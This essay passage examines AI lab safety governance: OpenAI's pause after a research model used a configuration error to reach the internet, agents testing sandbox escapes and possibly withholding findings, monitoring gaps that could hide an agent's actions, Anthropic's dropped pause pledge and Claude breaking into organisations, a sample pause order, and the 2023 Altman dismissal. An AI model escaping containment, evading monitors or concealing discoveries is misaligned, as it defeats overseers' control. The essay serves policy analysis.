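The new network controls failed on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that the company itself would judge.

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It did not announce this until 23 October, three weeks later.

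OpenAI tested its defences harder this time by setting teams of AI agents to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may exist. The testing agents were OpenAI's own models, and a model that aimed to escape later would have a reason not to report everything it found.

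No outsider is known to have confirmed that the restart was safe. Over the summer, METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators came more than six weeks after training resumed.

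Three days before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI published guidelines for its training safety cases that would make such decisions harder to make casually. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member writes a "dissent report" looking for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must answer it. The argument then goes to the head of safety, the chief scientist and either the head of research or a vice-president, any of whom can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

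The dissent report is an excellent idea, and the automatic pause removes the temptation to wait until morning. But everyone with a veto is a senior manager, and at least two of the three are responsible for research. The safety committee and auditors can read the argument but have no veto under these guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by staff or customers. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone wrote a dissent report before the restart.

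*GPT-6 Astra*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that pauses won't mean much if a company can train most of a new generation within a week. That is a good objection to a pause that only buys time, but a pause that ends in a stricter test can still change what happens next. Fast training makes the test more urgent, because a lead who restarts too early may have a stronger model before the committee's next meeting.

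### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a model's abilities. It removed that promise in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

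Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also thought that the science of testing models had proved too uncertain for sharp thresholds.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as a sign that methods for judging and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that the pledge mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that was becoming likely. The company also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

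On 19 August, Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safety hadn't changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had halted external hacking tests and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then it had also found that Claude had broken into real organisations.

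Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei postponed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

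These delays show that a company can pause without a binding pledge, but not that Anthropic would pause if it were behind, a case that the old promise covered and the new policy doesn't. In September Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had a clear edge among the strongest models. Altman rejected the February argument when he announced OpenAI's August pause. He wanted shared standards for the whole field but said OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI later said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, so Anthropic's worry about stopping alone has some basis.

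### A sample pause order

Suppose that one night in early June, an engineer's copy of the model at the imagined company sends a file to an outside address. The company's completed order might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At 02:10 on 3 June the model sent a file to an address outside the approved list |
| Ordered by | The head of security, at 02:35; the committee confirmed the order at 09:00 |
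| Scope | All training, testing and internal use of this model and every version made from it |
| Exceptions | Reading logs; alignment tests in an offline sandbox, without tools |
| Who verifies the stop | An outside evaluator, who by 4 June compares the list of running jobs with the computing power in use |
| The lead's role | May propose repairs and argue for a restart; may not approve one |
| Restart test, part 1 | Engineers reproduce the transfer, and the repair blocks it 20 times out of 20 |
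| Restart test, part 2 | Outside testers spend ten working days trying to reach the internet from the repaired system, and fail |
| Restart test, part 3 | The monitor catches all of 60 staged escapes that its builders haven't seen |
| Who verifies the restart test | The outside evaluator, and an internal reviewer who did not approve the original set-up |
| Who approves the restart | The committee, in writing |
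| Expiry | On 3 July the committee must renew the order with reasons, approve a restart or cancel the run. If it does nothing, the work stays stopped |
| Publication | The company announces the stop within three days, and any restart on the same day, naming who confirmed the test |

Suppose the monitor catches 59 of the 60 staged escapes. One miss in 60 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as nearly 8 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if there had been no misses. The lead will say that the monitor caught more than 98 per cent and that the miss was an odd case. Because the company wrote down the pass mark on 3 June, nobody has to argue about it at the end of the month with customers waiting. The team repairs the monitor and retests it with 60 new escapes.

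The committee must decide by the expiry date whether to renew the pause, and the lead cannot restart work just because the date has passed. An open-ended pause can turn into a cancellation that nobody chose, and staff will then hesitate to order another pause.

### The removal of Altman

OpenAI's board used the strongest remedy, removing the lead, on Friday 17 November 2023. Four of its six members, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and to remove Greg Brockman, the company's president, as the board's chair. They clearly had the legal power to do so, because the nonprofit's directors controlled the business and didn't need investors to agree. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and it heard the news only shortly before the public did.

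The board gave one reason in its statement, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and offered no example. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return broke down, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

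On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The letter said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. According to Transformer, 95 per cent of staff eventually signed. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The other three directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

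### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the board said too little. Staff complained in their letter that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. Shear reportedly told people that he wouldn't stay unless the board could show him some. The board had material, including Sutskever's file, so it could have said more. Perhaps the directors wanted to protect colleagues who had complained in confidence.

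The board also hadn't prepared a successor. Murati was soon working to bring Altman back, and Shear arrived without knowing the staff. The directors reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, so they seem to have been improvising. But it's hard to say how much a better successor would have helped, because even a respected insider would have needed an answer when staff asked what Altman had done.

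Staff and investors also had a financial reason to want him back. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Suppose an engineer's shares are worth $1 million if the company survives and nothing if it doesn't. The engineer's expected loss is $100,000 if the risk of collapse is 10 per cent, and $800,000 if it is 80 per cent. Every colleague who threatened to leave raised that risk, and Microsoft's offer made leaving much safer.

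The behavior of some people who didn't sign supports this explanation. Transformer names four who apparently held out, all known for their concerns about safety. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, later gave up his equity. But another non-signer, Jan Leike, still called on the board to resign, so money can't explain all of the anger.

The remaining explanation is that the board's grounds were weak. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal, and Shear said the board hadn't acted over any specific disagreement about safety. But the staff never saw the board's grounds, so their revolt isn't evidence of how strong those grounds were.

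The combination of a thin explanation and the ease of leaving probably caused most of the damage. Staff may accept losing a popular leader, or at least wait a week, if they have heard a specific, documented charge, but they have little reason to if they have heard only one sentence and have another job waiting.

### The case for bringing him back

Many people at OpenAI thought the reversal was right, and not only because they liked Altman. Murati and Sutskever both feared the company would collapse. If most of its researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same models in a company with no charitable mission or nonprofit board. The attorneys general could not have negotiated their later safeguards with a nonprofit that no longer controlled anything important. Altman had also lost his job without a chance to answer the charges.

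Later events make the reversal look more damaging. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 Altman was on the board's safety committee, along with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. He helped to oversee his own decisions as lead until he left the committee that September. Tech Brew, summarising the *New Yorker*'s investigation, reports that Altman's allies have since filled the board that once had the power to dismiss him. Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, though not all of them said why.

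By the Tuesday, reinstating Altman was probably the least harmful choice left. The directors' serious mistakes came before they voted.

### What to prepare before the vote

A board should know who would replace the lead before it needs a replacement. That person should have agreed to serve, should understand the systems and should have practised, perhaps by making the containment decisions for two weeks each year while the lead is away. Not For Private Gain pointed out that in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still had no chief executive of its own. If its directors had wanted to replace Altman then, they would have had no senior employee outside the business to manage the change.

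The company must also be able to take away the lead's technical control within minutes. The head of security should keep a current list of who can start training runs, copy a model, change its monitors or grant access to others. No one should be able to do any of these things alone. The board needs a tested way to cancel the lead's credentials, including any held by assistants or automated agents acting in the lead's name. The board should also decide which runs will stop during the handover.

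Locking a former leader out of the building achieves less. Altman came to OpenAI's offices wearing a guest badge two days after his dismissal. Microsoft already ran the computers that OpenAI depended on and had rights to much of its technology. A board that relies on an outside supplier for computing should make sure the contract doesn't let the supplier cut off service because the chief executive has changed.

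The statement of reasons should be ready before the vote, approved by a lawyer and including the lead's answer. At the imagined company, it might say that the lead told directors a repeated download caused the March alert, that this doesn't match the logs, and that the lead had opened a note pointing out the mismatch. Staff may dispute the statement, but they will have been told what happened.

The directors should tell staff about the lead's removal in person, on the same day, and take their questions. The board can't force staff to stay, since California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, but it can promise that a planned share sale will go ahead and that nobody will suffer for having supported the old leader. Major investors should hear the reasons shortly before the public does, and the board should know beforehand how many months the company could operate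 if they withheld new money.

A board that isn't ready to do all this should usually suspend the lead first. In 2023 OpenAI's directors could have suspended Altman for 30 days, given his containment decisions to someone else and hired an outside investigator. Shear promised such an investigation after taking over, but by then most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. A suspension might have provoked the same letter, but the directors would have been asking staff to wait a month for evidence rather than accept a permanent decision without any.
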